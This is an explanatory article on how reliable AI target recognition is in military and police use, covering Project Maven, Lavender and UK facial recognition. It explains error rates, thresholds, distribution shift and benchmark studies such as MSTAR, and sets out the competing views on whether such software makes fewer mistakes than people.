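# Reliability of AI target recognition in military and policing systems

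## What target recognition systems do and how their errors are counted

Target recognition software detects an object, place or person in data and assigns it a category or identity, on which soldiers or police officers may then act. The data may be drone video, a radar image, phone records or street camera images. The output may be the word "truck", a number between 1 and 100, or a name. Engineers have worked on the technology for about fifty years, at first to find vehicles and ships in radar images. Police forces now use a version of it to find wanted people in crowds.

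Target recognition software can mark something as a target that is not one (a false positive) or miss a real target (a false negative). The measured rate of each error depends on the task, the settings users choose and the test data, so a claim that a system is "90 per cent accurate" means very little without those details.

### Three different tasks

The oldest task is recognising objects in imagery, in which a model marks where something is in a picture and what it is. Military engineers grade this task by how fine a distinction the software has to draw. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), a tutorial from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the grades for ground combat. Detection means separating a target from the background. Classification means telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition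 means telling a truck from a tank, and identification means telling an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. Ratches places "fingerprinting" above these, which means picking out one particular vehicle, such as the car that brought a roadside bomb. He reports that performance falls off significantly after detection, so a system's success at finding vehicles is only weak evidence that it can tell whose they are.

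The best-known programme of this kind is Project Maven. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work founded it in April 2017 with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (US Department of Defense, 2017). The memo called for a data-labelling effort and for algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against ISIS. Later that year, the project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said that its immediate focus was 38 classes of object and that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" (US Department of Defense, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*).

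The Maven Smart System is a product of that programme, and people often confuse the two. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "Maven" only for the whole effort, including the recognition models. The Smart System is the platform, built by Palantir, that shows the models' detections on a map alongside other intelligence and lets a user plan a strike from the same screen. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the US military has adopted such systems at combatant command headquarters around the world. According to CSIS, the Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

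Other systems score people from records and need not use images. The software compares an agency's data on a person with its data on known militants and estimates the likelihood that the person is also a militant. The most frequently discussed example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. Much of what the public knows about it comes from an investigation that the sister publications +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. Fortune (2024) and Longreads (2024) relayed its report that the army used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. According to a passage of the investigation in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives, searched for those characteristics in the general population, and gave each person a rating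 from 1 to 100.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a written response to the *Guardian*, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said the "system" is a database for cross-referencing and that analysts must examine every target independently. In both accounts analysts consult software about people, but the accounts differ on whether the software identified those people as suspects or only helped analysts organize information about people already under suspicion.

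Police forces care most about matching a face to a list. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, divides this task into three steps: the software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database to give a similarity score. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for matches to a stored image, such as a still from a CCTV camera. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, and police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. A live system either raises an alert or does not, whereas a retrospective search gives an operator a list of the most similar images. That list usually shows several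 people, at most one of whom is the suspect, so the result also depends on which image the operator chooses.

The three tasks differ most in what it takes to show that an answer was wrong. Someone can inspect a vehicle to see whether it is a tank. Police can check a stopped man's identity documents. Whether a person is a militant depends on how "militant" is defined and on facts about conduct and membership that no sensor records directly. Nobody will ever establish those facts for most of the people a system scores. A good result on vehicles is therefore little evidence of how well software can score people.

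### From the sensor to the strike

Suppose a drone films a truck half hidden under trees at the edge of a village. Software first cleans the frame by removing noise, steadying the picture and correcting dead pixels. A detector then reduces the frame to a few candidate regions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a radar design, proposed by Lincoln Laboratory in 1993, that did this in two passes. A fast pass discarded obvious background, and a slower one separated real targets from natural clutter that resembled them. Some designers tune the first detector to catch nearly every target and rely on later stages to remove false alarms, because those stages cannot recover a truck that the detector has discarded.

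A classifier compares the features of each remaining region with what it learned in training and returns a category and a score, such as "military truck, 0.72". The score is not necessarily a probability, though readers tend to take it for one. The trade site Unmanned Systems Technology, summarising the vendor Sightline Intelligence, warns that confidence scores express relative certainty, not the statistical chance of being correct. A score of 0.72 means "right 72 times in 100" only if someone has compared the scores with outcomes and found that they agree, a property engineers call calibration. Without that check, the scores only rank detections from most to least certain.

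The system then reports a target only if the score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the truck appears on the analyst's screen (in the Maven Smart System, it would be inside a yellow box). With a threshold of 0.8, nothing appears, and the analyst has no sign that the software scored the truck.

Video complicates this because a model may assess each frame separately. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, described what happened when its first algorithms reached US forces in Somalia (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). She said the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next, so detections flickered on and off. It was also "picking up everything", and analysts soon stopped using it. Tracking an object across frames reduces some of the flickering, which is one reason a model's score on single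 images can differ from the whole system's performance.

People still do most of the remaining work, though less than they used to. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised with the Smart System: finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering down to the lawful ones, ranking those, assigning them to firing units, and firing. Recognition software contributes to the early steps. Whether a target is lawful is a separate judgement, because a correctly labelled military truck may be carrying wounded soldiers. Once the chain of command approves a target, a user can compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Manson, relying on reporting from 2023 and 2024, counted six points in the military's decision cycle at which a human took part. With the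 Smart System, computers replaced the human at three of them and left the human as a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Live facial recognition involves far fewer steps. The alert goes to officers near the camera, who decide how to respond.

### Counting the errors

To measure errors, a tester runs the system on examples whose right answers are already known and sorts the results into a table called a confusion matrix. Take an invented test with 1,100 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks and 1,000 are something else. With the threshold at 0.6 the results are these:

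| | System reports a military truck | System reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Really a military truck (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Really something else (1,000) | 20 false positives | 980 true negatives |

Three rates follow, and each has its own denominator.

- The **false negative rate** is the share of real targets that the system misses: 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. Its complement, the 80 per cent that the system finds, appears as "recall" in machine learning and "probability of detection" in military work; the face recognition equivalent is the true positive identification rate.
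- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-targets that the system marks: 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of the system's reports that are correct: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.

The same 20 mistakes mean that the system wrongly marks one in fifty harmless vehicles and that one in five of its reports is wrong. The driver of a harmless vehicle would want to know the first figure, the false positive rate. An officer looking at a yellow box needs the precision, which is the share of reports that are correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines, so a precision figure from a test with many targets will not hold where targets are rare.

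Moving the threshold changes all three rates at once:

| Threshold | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False positives | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 40% | 0.5% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 2% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 9% | 50% |

The right row depends on whether a false alarm or a missed target is worse. A unit that expects an armoured attack may accept ninety false alarms to catch ten more trucks, while a police force that stops people in the street has reason to prefer the top row. The people who operate a system make this choice, even if they do not think of it that way.

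Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this. At a threshold of 0.4, the system gets 1,000 of its 1,100 answers right, about 91 per cent. A system that never reported anything would score the same, because it would be right about all 1,000 other vehicles.

Military testers plot hits against false alarms on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the whole trade-off between them. In the procedure Ratches describes, the tester ranks every detection by confidence and works down from the top, counting each as a hit if it falls within a set distance of a real target and as a false alarm if it does not. A better system's curve lies higher and further to the left. An image has no fixed number of non-targets to divide false alarms by, so testers usually report false alarms per square kilometre for airborne sensors and per square degree of view for ground sensors.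 Neither rate can be converted into the percentages above without further assumptions.

Research papers more often report mean average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over all the categories of object. A detection counts as correct only if the system's box overlaps the true box by enough, and researchers choose the threshold. Zhou and colleagues list versions that require 50 per cent overlap, a stricter 75 per cent, or an average over ten overlap thresholds. When an object is small, an error of a few pixels can be enough to make a detection count as wrong.

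The error rate reported for a police system depends heavily on the denominator. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003 per cent. The ten false alerts were about 0.5 per cent of all alerts, but 0.0003 per cent of the millions of faces that passed the cameras. Neither rate includes wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

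### Training, labels and ground truth

Modern recognition systems learn what a truck looks like from examples, not from written rules. Developers collect thousands of examples, attach an answer to each (the training label), and run a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model learns whatever separates the labels in those examples, which may not be what its developers intended. Labelling is a large part of the work. Cukor described "a large group" of government analysts and engineers cleaning Maven's data, with a commercial labelling company supporting them on classified and unclassified networks.

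Testing also requires correct answers, which testers call the ground truth. The test examples must be ones the model did not see in training, because a model can do well on familiar pictures just because it was fitted to them. For vehicles, producing ground truth is tedious but straightforward. Somebody records where each vehicle stood and draws a box around it. Choosing which vehicles and scenes to include is more contentious. The same truck looks different in infrared by day and by night, after rain, in motion or under camouflage, and no test can sample every combination. According to Ratches, whether the chosen sample represents real operations is usually "a major bone of contention" between the government evaluator and the company that built the algorithm.

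Ratches describes an attempt to test detectors on simulated infrared scenes instead of real ones. Detection rates were close to those on real scenes, but false alarm rates were very different, which a developer who checked only detections would have missed. The difference probably arose because the simulated backgrounds lacked the clutter that confuses a detector in the field.

Errors are harder to count when the targets are people, because a label such as "militant" is a judgement that an analyst or agency has already made. If testers take their ground truth from the same files, a high score shows that the software's output matches those judgements, not that the judgements were right.

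### From radar research to deep learning

The field began with radar because radar works at night and through cloud. In 1951 Carl Wiley proposed the principle behind synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving platform into one sharp image. The launch of the satellite Seasat-A in 1978 gave researchers more real data. Zhou and colleagues divide what followed into four stages. Until the 1990s researchers mostly modelled the physics of radar echoes and the statistics of background clutter. Their most lasting result was the constant false alarm rate detector, which estimates the clutter around each point and adjusts the detection threshold to keep false alarms at a preset level. Designers therefore had to trade false alarms against misses from early on.

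From the 1990s, engineers designed by hand the features that classifiers used, such as shapes, textures and strong points of reflection. The release of MSTAR, a shared American data set of 14,557 radar images of ten types of vehicle, let them compare methods on equal terms. Progress outside the laboratory was slower. In 2011, Ratches judged the reliability of automatic recognition unacceptable in all but a few military situations. False alarms on cluttered ground could be so frequent that operators would switch the system off. People were still much better at telling targets apart, but they were slow, and software help could cut the time to find a target to about a tenth. He thought that fully automatic recognition might prove unattainable. He also noted that soldiers had once needed only to detect a person but now needed to know whether that person meant harm.

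His verdict predates the spread of deep learning, which replaced hand-made features with ones that layered neural networks learn from labelled images. In the 2010s these networks became the main method in radar recognition, as in the rest of computer vision, and Maven applied them to drone video. Manson recounts that after the poor start in Somalia, an algorithm there spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some of the doubters changed their minds. She also describes the technology as "extremely shonky" for years afterwards. Probasco reports that by 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps could match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in that cell. This comparison shows a gain in staffing and speed but doesn't include an error rate.

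Zhou and colleagues consider the MSTAR test close to saturated because the best methods now score so high on it. But models trained under its standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle or the sensor changes. This is partly why researchers have tried since about 2020 to build radar physics back into the networks.

### Where opinion divides

There are three views of these systems. The first is that they make fewer mistakes than people do. Its supporters compare the software with a tired analyst who has too much video to watch, and they expect it to make the use of force more discriminating. CSIS writes that the Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. The second view is that recognition is reliable only in the conditions in which it has been tested. Some in the industry agree, including Sightline, which sells such software and describes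 the test set as a "confidence envelope" beyond which performance is unknown. The third view is that combatant status cannot be determined from data, because a civilian loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities, and a pattern in someone's records is not such an act. People who hold this view can still accept that software finds tanks well. Human Rights Watch (2024), which calls Lavender's ratings problematic and risky, is close to this third view.

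Much of the disagreement is about facts. If training labels do not mean what their users think they mean, better models will not answer the third view. Those who trust the test results and those who trust them only within the tested conditions disagree mainly about whether published error rates describe the errors made in use. All sides appeal to the human reviewer, either as the safeguard that catches the machine's mistakes or as someone too hurried to catch them. If the systems do make fewer errors than people, civilian harm should have fallen where armies use them, provided other conditions stayed the same, which they seldom do in war.

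## The view that recognition systems make fewer mistakes than people

Supporters of target recognition software argue that it makes fewer mistakes than the tired analyst who would otherwise do the work, though they seldom claim that it is free of error. By their reasoning, a detector that misses one truck in five is still an improvement if an analyst near the end of a long shift misses more.

### Tired analysts and unwatched video

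Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, quotes Project Maven's chief, Drew Cukor, who saw humans as the problem with war: "They're materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired." Cukor wanted to reduce the mistakes in which US forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops, and he believed people would do better with help from machines.

Drone video was an obvious first use for recognition systems. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes labelling imagery as tedious work that can lead to burnout and errors from fatigue. CSIS writes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, and cites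 an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. When nobody would otherwise look, even a detector that misses many targets is an improvement, provided someone has time to deal with its false alarms.

Maven's supporters also cite particular cases. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said that the software quickly detected a farmer crossing a field that US forces were about to strike. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, but still called off the strike in time. On other occasions the software found Marines during a fight fast enough for their own side to account for them before calling in a missile. It also found the person in the bushes during a live raid in Somalia.

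These catches are real, but they are also the ones that people remembered. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at the time of the Somalia raid (a precision below 50 per cent), so analysts who received the useful alert also received many false ones. The anecdotes also leave out how many people the analysts saw and the software missed, which one would need to know to judge whether the software did better than the analysts.

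A senior member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot, because it would have recognised patterns that people missed. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. As a general claim, this is false. Manson reports that Maven's early models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and, once, a cloud for a school bus, an error that even a tired analyst is unlikely to make.

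### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, the youngest aged two. Days earlier, a suicide bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans, and US forces expected another attack. A strike cell in Qatar had followed a white Toyota Corolla through the city for eight hours, believing that its driver was a threat to the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists three of his children and a cousin among the dead.

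Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, investigated the strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved in the operation, and concluded that they had truly believed they were targeting an imminent threat. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The Intercept (2021) reports that ordinary acts, such as picking up a laptop bag and driving a very common model of car, helped make Ahmadi look suspicious.

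Said also found that a child was visible on the surveillance video two minutes before the strike. He told reporters that analysts could easily have missed it, according to The Washington Times (2021). He had weeks to study the data, and he pointed out in Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that the strike cell had only a few hours with the same data.

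This is close to the situation that Cukor had in mind, with frightened people reading video against the clock. The strike cell had no help from Maven. One member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten Afghans "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on military drone feeds had not suffered delays, for which he blamed the resistance at Google. (Google had decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract, after protests by its employees.)

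The claim is plausible for the last two minutes of the operation, when a person detector might well have marked the child. Somebody would still have had to notice the mark, pass on the warning and stop the strike, and communication was already failing. But the farmer's case suggests that this can happen.

The claim is weak for the eight hours before that, because the cell's main error was about who Ahmadi was and what he was doing. A flawless object detector would have reported a car, a man and a bag, but not that the man was an aid worker on his rounds. It might even have helped the cell to follow the wrong man more reliably. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports Said's conclusion that the interpretation of the intelligence was flawed, a step that object detection does not perform.

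The claim about delay is also doubtful. Kraus reports that by 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and that the project kept using Google's algorithms until early 2020. Google's departure may have slowed the work, but it does not by itself explain why this strike cell did not use the software three years later. Investigators could run the surveillance video through the detectors Maven had in 2021 to see whether they marked the child. The Pentagon has kept the full investigation classified, so someone inside the government would probably have to run that test.

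### Matching unfamiliar faces

The police version of the argument is supported by better numbers. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, psychologists who study public attitudes to face recognition, set them out in an article on the University of Reading website. In two standard laboratory tests, people decide whether two photographs shown side by side are of the same person. Error rates were up to 32.5 per cent in one test and 34 per cent in the other. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so these people did not do much better than chance.

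Ritchie and Gray compare this with tests of software. The 16 leading algorithms in the evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should recognise when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent. The UK's National Physical Laboratory found that the system British police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99 per cent of cases.

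A gap that wide is hard to explain away, but the human and machine figures come from different tests. The volunteers judged pairs of photographs, whereas the police system searches a whole database. The search is harder in one respect, because every extra face adds another chance of a false match. But the software may have had easier photographs. If the designers of the human tests chose difficult pairs to separate good matchers from poor ones, the volunteers' error rates will be higher than they would be on ordinary pictures. The human figures also combine false positives and false negatives, which the NIST results list separately. How well the software's figures apply to street cameras is a separate dispute.

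Face matching supports this view better than any evidence from the battlefield does, because testers know whether two photographs show the same person. Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, has cited 1,700 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in favour of the technology, but that figure counts useful results and leaves out the errors.

The human error rates cited in favor of recognition systems also cast doubt on officers' ability to check the systems' alerts. When a live system raises an alert, an officer compares the face on the screen with the face in the street. This is much the same task that people did so badly in the laboratory, although the officer can also ask for identification.

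### Sixty per cent against 84

Soldiers were more accurate than Maven in a direct comparison that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Two accounts of Bloomberg's report differ on what the soldiers and the software had to identify. According to Nordot, a news platform, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven is closer to 60 per cent and does much worse in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same percentages for "objects" and says that the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

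On Ratches's scale for ground targets, finding an object is far easier than telling a tank from a truck, so 60 per cent accuracy could be a poor result on the first task and a fair one on the second. Whichever task was meant, the software was wrong two and a half times as often as the people (40 per cent against 16), which is evidence against the view that machines already make fewer mistakes.

Neither account of the comparison between analysts and software gives the number of images, the time the analysts had for each one or the number of false alarms on either side. Neither makes clear whether both were given the same images. "Correct 60 per cent of the time" could mean either recall (the share of tanks found) or precision (the share of reports that were right).

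### What a fair comparison requires

An invented example shows how much the missing details could change the result. A drone unit collects 1,000 images in a day, 100 of which show a tank. Analysts recognise 84 per cent of the tanks in the images they look at, and the software marks 60 per cent of all the tanks.

| How the unit works | Images the analysts look at | Tanks found |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone, with time for every image | 1,000 | 84 |
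| Analysts alone, with time for a random 200 | 200 | about 17 |
| Software first, with 90 false alarms; analysts check every marked image | 150 | about 50 |
| Software first, with 540 false alarms; analysts have time for 200 of the 600 marked images | 200 | about 17 |

When analysts have unlimited time, using the software as a filter does harm, because they never see the 40 tanks it missed. When time is short, the software triples the number of tanks they find. In the last row, it is no better than picking images at random, because it marks 60 per cent of the images that show tanks and 60 per cent of those that don't. The hit rate is 60 per cent in both of the bottom rows, so commanders who see only that figure cannot tell which of the two systems they have bought.

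A fair test therefore gives people and software the same images and the same time, and counts misses and false alarms separately for both. Because the case for software relies on human fatigue, some of the people should be well into a shift. The tester also has to set the software's threshold. One way is to lower it until the software finds 84 per cent of the tanks, as the soldiers did, and then compare false alarms. If the software can't reach 84 per cent without a very large number of false alarms, that result counts against it.

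The test should also measure people and software working together, because that is how armies and police forces say they use it. The result depends on how the two divide the work. If both examine every image and either can report a tank, it also depends on whether they miss the same tanks. Analysts who miss 16 per cent of tanks and software that misses 40 per cent will both overlook about 6 tanks in 100 if their misses are unrelated, so the pair will find 94. If the software finds only the easy tanks that the analysts would have found anyway, the pair will find 84 and have extra false alarms to sort through. The case of the man in the bushes in Somalia suggests that people and software miss some different targets, but a single case cannot show how many.

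Design details can change these numbers. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson recalled that Maven's developers had to decide whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob. A blob could hide something carried on the person's shoulder, such as a weapon. She also described an American strike in Afghanistan in 2001 that hit US operators. The device they used to call it in had run out of battery, and when it came back on it had reset the target coordinates to its own position. Testing only the device or only the soldiers would probably not have exposed that fault. Kraus cites an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A team that works this way makes errors at about the same rate as its software, however accurate its members would be on their own.

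The phrase "fewer mistakes" is also ambiguous, since it may mean fewer per decision or fewer in total. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000. To use invented error rates, if the share of wrong targets fell from 10 per cent of 100 to 2 per cent of 1,000, the number of mistakes would double from 10 to 20. Kraus similarly worries that efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

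### The reply that software improves

Maven's builders knew that the early software was poor. Cukor said that to other people it was "just a bag of potato chips". He argued that it would get better, and that the only way to improve it and teach operators when to trust it was to use it in real operations before it was reliable. Manson calls the decision to use it that early one of Cukor's most controversial.

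There is evidence that Maven's software has improved. In December 2017, a few days into trials in the Middle East, it identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Defense One reported that this rose to about 80 per cent after little more than a week and a handful of updates, and Trajectory Magazine repeats the figure. The 60 per cent reported in 2024 came from different imagery and a different task, so it doesn't mean that Maven had since got worse. In early 2022, when the 18th Airborne Corps began to help Ukraine, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks. Manson told Bateman that the team collected more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better models, and retrained the algorithms overnight on the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The algorithms then began to find things.

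Retraining can improve the software quickly, so a two-year-old comparison is weak evidence about the software now in use. But the claim that the software now makes fewer mistakes than analysts is a forecast until someone repeats the comparison. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no new error rate for either the software or the analysts. Manson notes that algorithms tend to become less accurate over time, so a good test result becomes less reliable as it ages.

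The reply also accepts that for a while soldiers will use software that performs worse than they do. How much that matters depends on what the software is used for. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Learning by doing is easy to defend for that kind of problem, but much harder once a detection can lead to a strike within minutes.

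Improvement on one task also does not necessarily carry over to another. Maven's algorithms had learned to find things like tanks in satellite images, and developers tried to adapt them to recognise Chinese warships from drones for a possible war over Taiwan. They collected a large new dataset, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a destroyer. But on a small drone boat, spray on the lens sometimes made them lose track of a ship. In March 2026, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on these drones.

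## The view that recognition is reliable only in tested conditions

On this view, a recognition system has a different error rate in each set of conditions, such as dry desert at noon or wet jungle at dusk, and nobody knows its rate in conditions that haven't been tested. For example, spray on a lens changes the pictures that reach a model, so a test engineer would want to measure the model's errors again with wet lenses before trusting it at sea. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, describes the usual military standard in similar terms, with a system trusted if testers have shown that it gives accurate and repeatable results "under its expected conditions of use".

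Engineers who hold this view can accept that software beats tired analysts wherever someone has run a fair test, but they object when a buyer assumes the result holds in another country or season. They also know that no test can cover everything. A test plan with five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and four viewing angles has 80 combinations. Measuring the error rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 labelled examples per combination, or 8,000 in all. Varying the camera or the time of day would require more.

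### What can change between the test and the field

A test measures a system's errors on examples from one distribution, P(x, y), which gives how often each input x, such as a picture, occurs with each right answer y, such as "tank". Distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one that occurs when the system is used. Engineers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

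Snowfall changes the distribution of input images, P(x). The correct label for any given image stays the same, because a tank in snow is still a tank. A perfect classifier would still label every image correctly, but a real one has only fitted its rules to the images in its training set. If few of those showed snow, nobody has checked how well the rules work in snowy conditions.

The share of targets, P(y), changes when a unit moves its drone from an armoured front to a market town. This can lower precision even if each type of vehicle looks just as it did in the test. The invented system described earlier finds 80 per cent of military trucks and wrongly marks 2 per cent of other vehicles. In its test, 100 of 1,100 vehicles were military trucks, and its precision was 80 per cent. If only 10 of 1,100 are military trucks, it finds 8 of them and wrongly marks about 22 other vehicles, so its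 precision falls to 27 per cent even though its error rates haven't changed.

When an army captures enemy tanks and puts them to use, the correct label for the same picture changes from "enemy" to "ours", which changes P(y|x). The correct label for a place can change too. On the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school's site had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The information on file for that location was therefore years out of date, whatever part software played in the strike. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told Livingstone that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and former military officials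 blamed people rather than AI.

How to fix a recognition system depends on what has changed. Snow requires new training images, a rarer target may require only a higher detection threshold, and a captured tank requires new labels. In war, these changes often happen together.

### What the MSTAR benchmark measures

MSTAR, the American radar benchmark, is the most thoroughly studied example of a high score that depends on test conditions. Its ten vehicles include the T-72 tank, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and is tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now score about 99 per cent.

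*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes several harder versions of the test. These involve training at 17 degrees and testing at 30 or 45, or testing on different versions of the T-72 tank and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. Zhou and colleagues give a physical reason why models often do worse on these tests. A radar image of a vehicle consists largely of a few strong echoes, and even a small change of angle can alter which echoes dominate. Two images of the same tank then look less alike, and images of different vehicles become harder to tell apart.

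Researchers have known for twenty years about another weakness in the standard test. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that the background stays the same between the training and test images, so a model may use the ground to classify the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect by blanking out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

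A network can also recognise a target from the vehicle alone. When Shaya kept a square around the vehicle and blanked out the rest of the image, accuracy was 98.5 per cent. In an earlier experiment that he cites, Belloni and colleagues removed the ground and accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33. The results differ because their network had trained on whole images and learned to rely partly on the ground, whereas Shaya's had trained without the ground from the start. The vehicle contains enough information for recognition, but training on whole images does not force a network to rely on the vehicle alone.

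Newer data have not removed the problem. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese set of radar images, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, and one of its official tests trains a network on two simple scenes and tests it on three cluttered ones. Shaya ran the same controls on it:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
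| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network in the last row had scored 96.8 per cent on unseen images from the scenes it was trained on. In new scenes, removing the ground from the images raised its accuracy by eight percentage points, so the ground had been causing some of its errors.

Shaya concentrates on the background, but in his results it appears to account for only a small part of the fall. When the network was given only a square around the vehicle, accuracy still dropped from 94.7 per cent in familiar scenes to 30.8 per cent in new ones. The square was 80 pixels wide and the vehicles typically measured 45, so some ground remained, and one of the two training scenes contained only 11 of the 40 types. Nobody has yet separated these causes. The study is one author's work with one main network, though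 its scores on whole images fall within the range of the benchmark's official results (12.9 to 33.6 per cent).

He also varied the viewing angle while holding the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Their accuracy averaged 57 per cent at angles 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees away and 26 per cent at 45 degrees away. Results varied widely around these averages. For the same 15-degree difference, a network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45, while one trained at 45 scored 42 per cent at 60. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

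These results support a less absolute version of the engineers' view. Performance declines with distance from the tested conditions instead of dropping to nothing just outside them. An engineer who has measured the decline can estimate how far beyond those conditions a result is likely to hold, at least for something as easy to measure as an angle.

### Results from military systems

The best-known military example is an experimental American program for finding missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives his account. The program performed well with its first sensor, which viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly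 above, the program's accuracy was about 25 per cent, while its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though the article calls the change "a subtle tweak". Simpson did not say how many images were used, and nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change caused the poor result. Air Force Times later wrote that the system had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which makes a test with a second sensor sound like a trial in combat.

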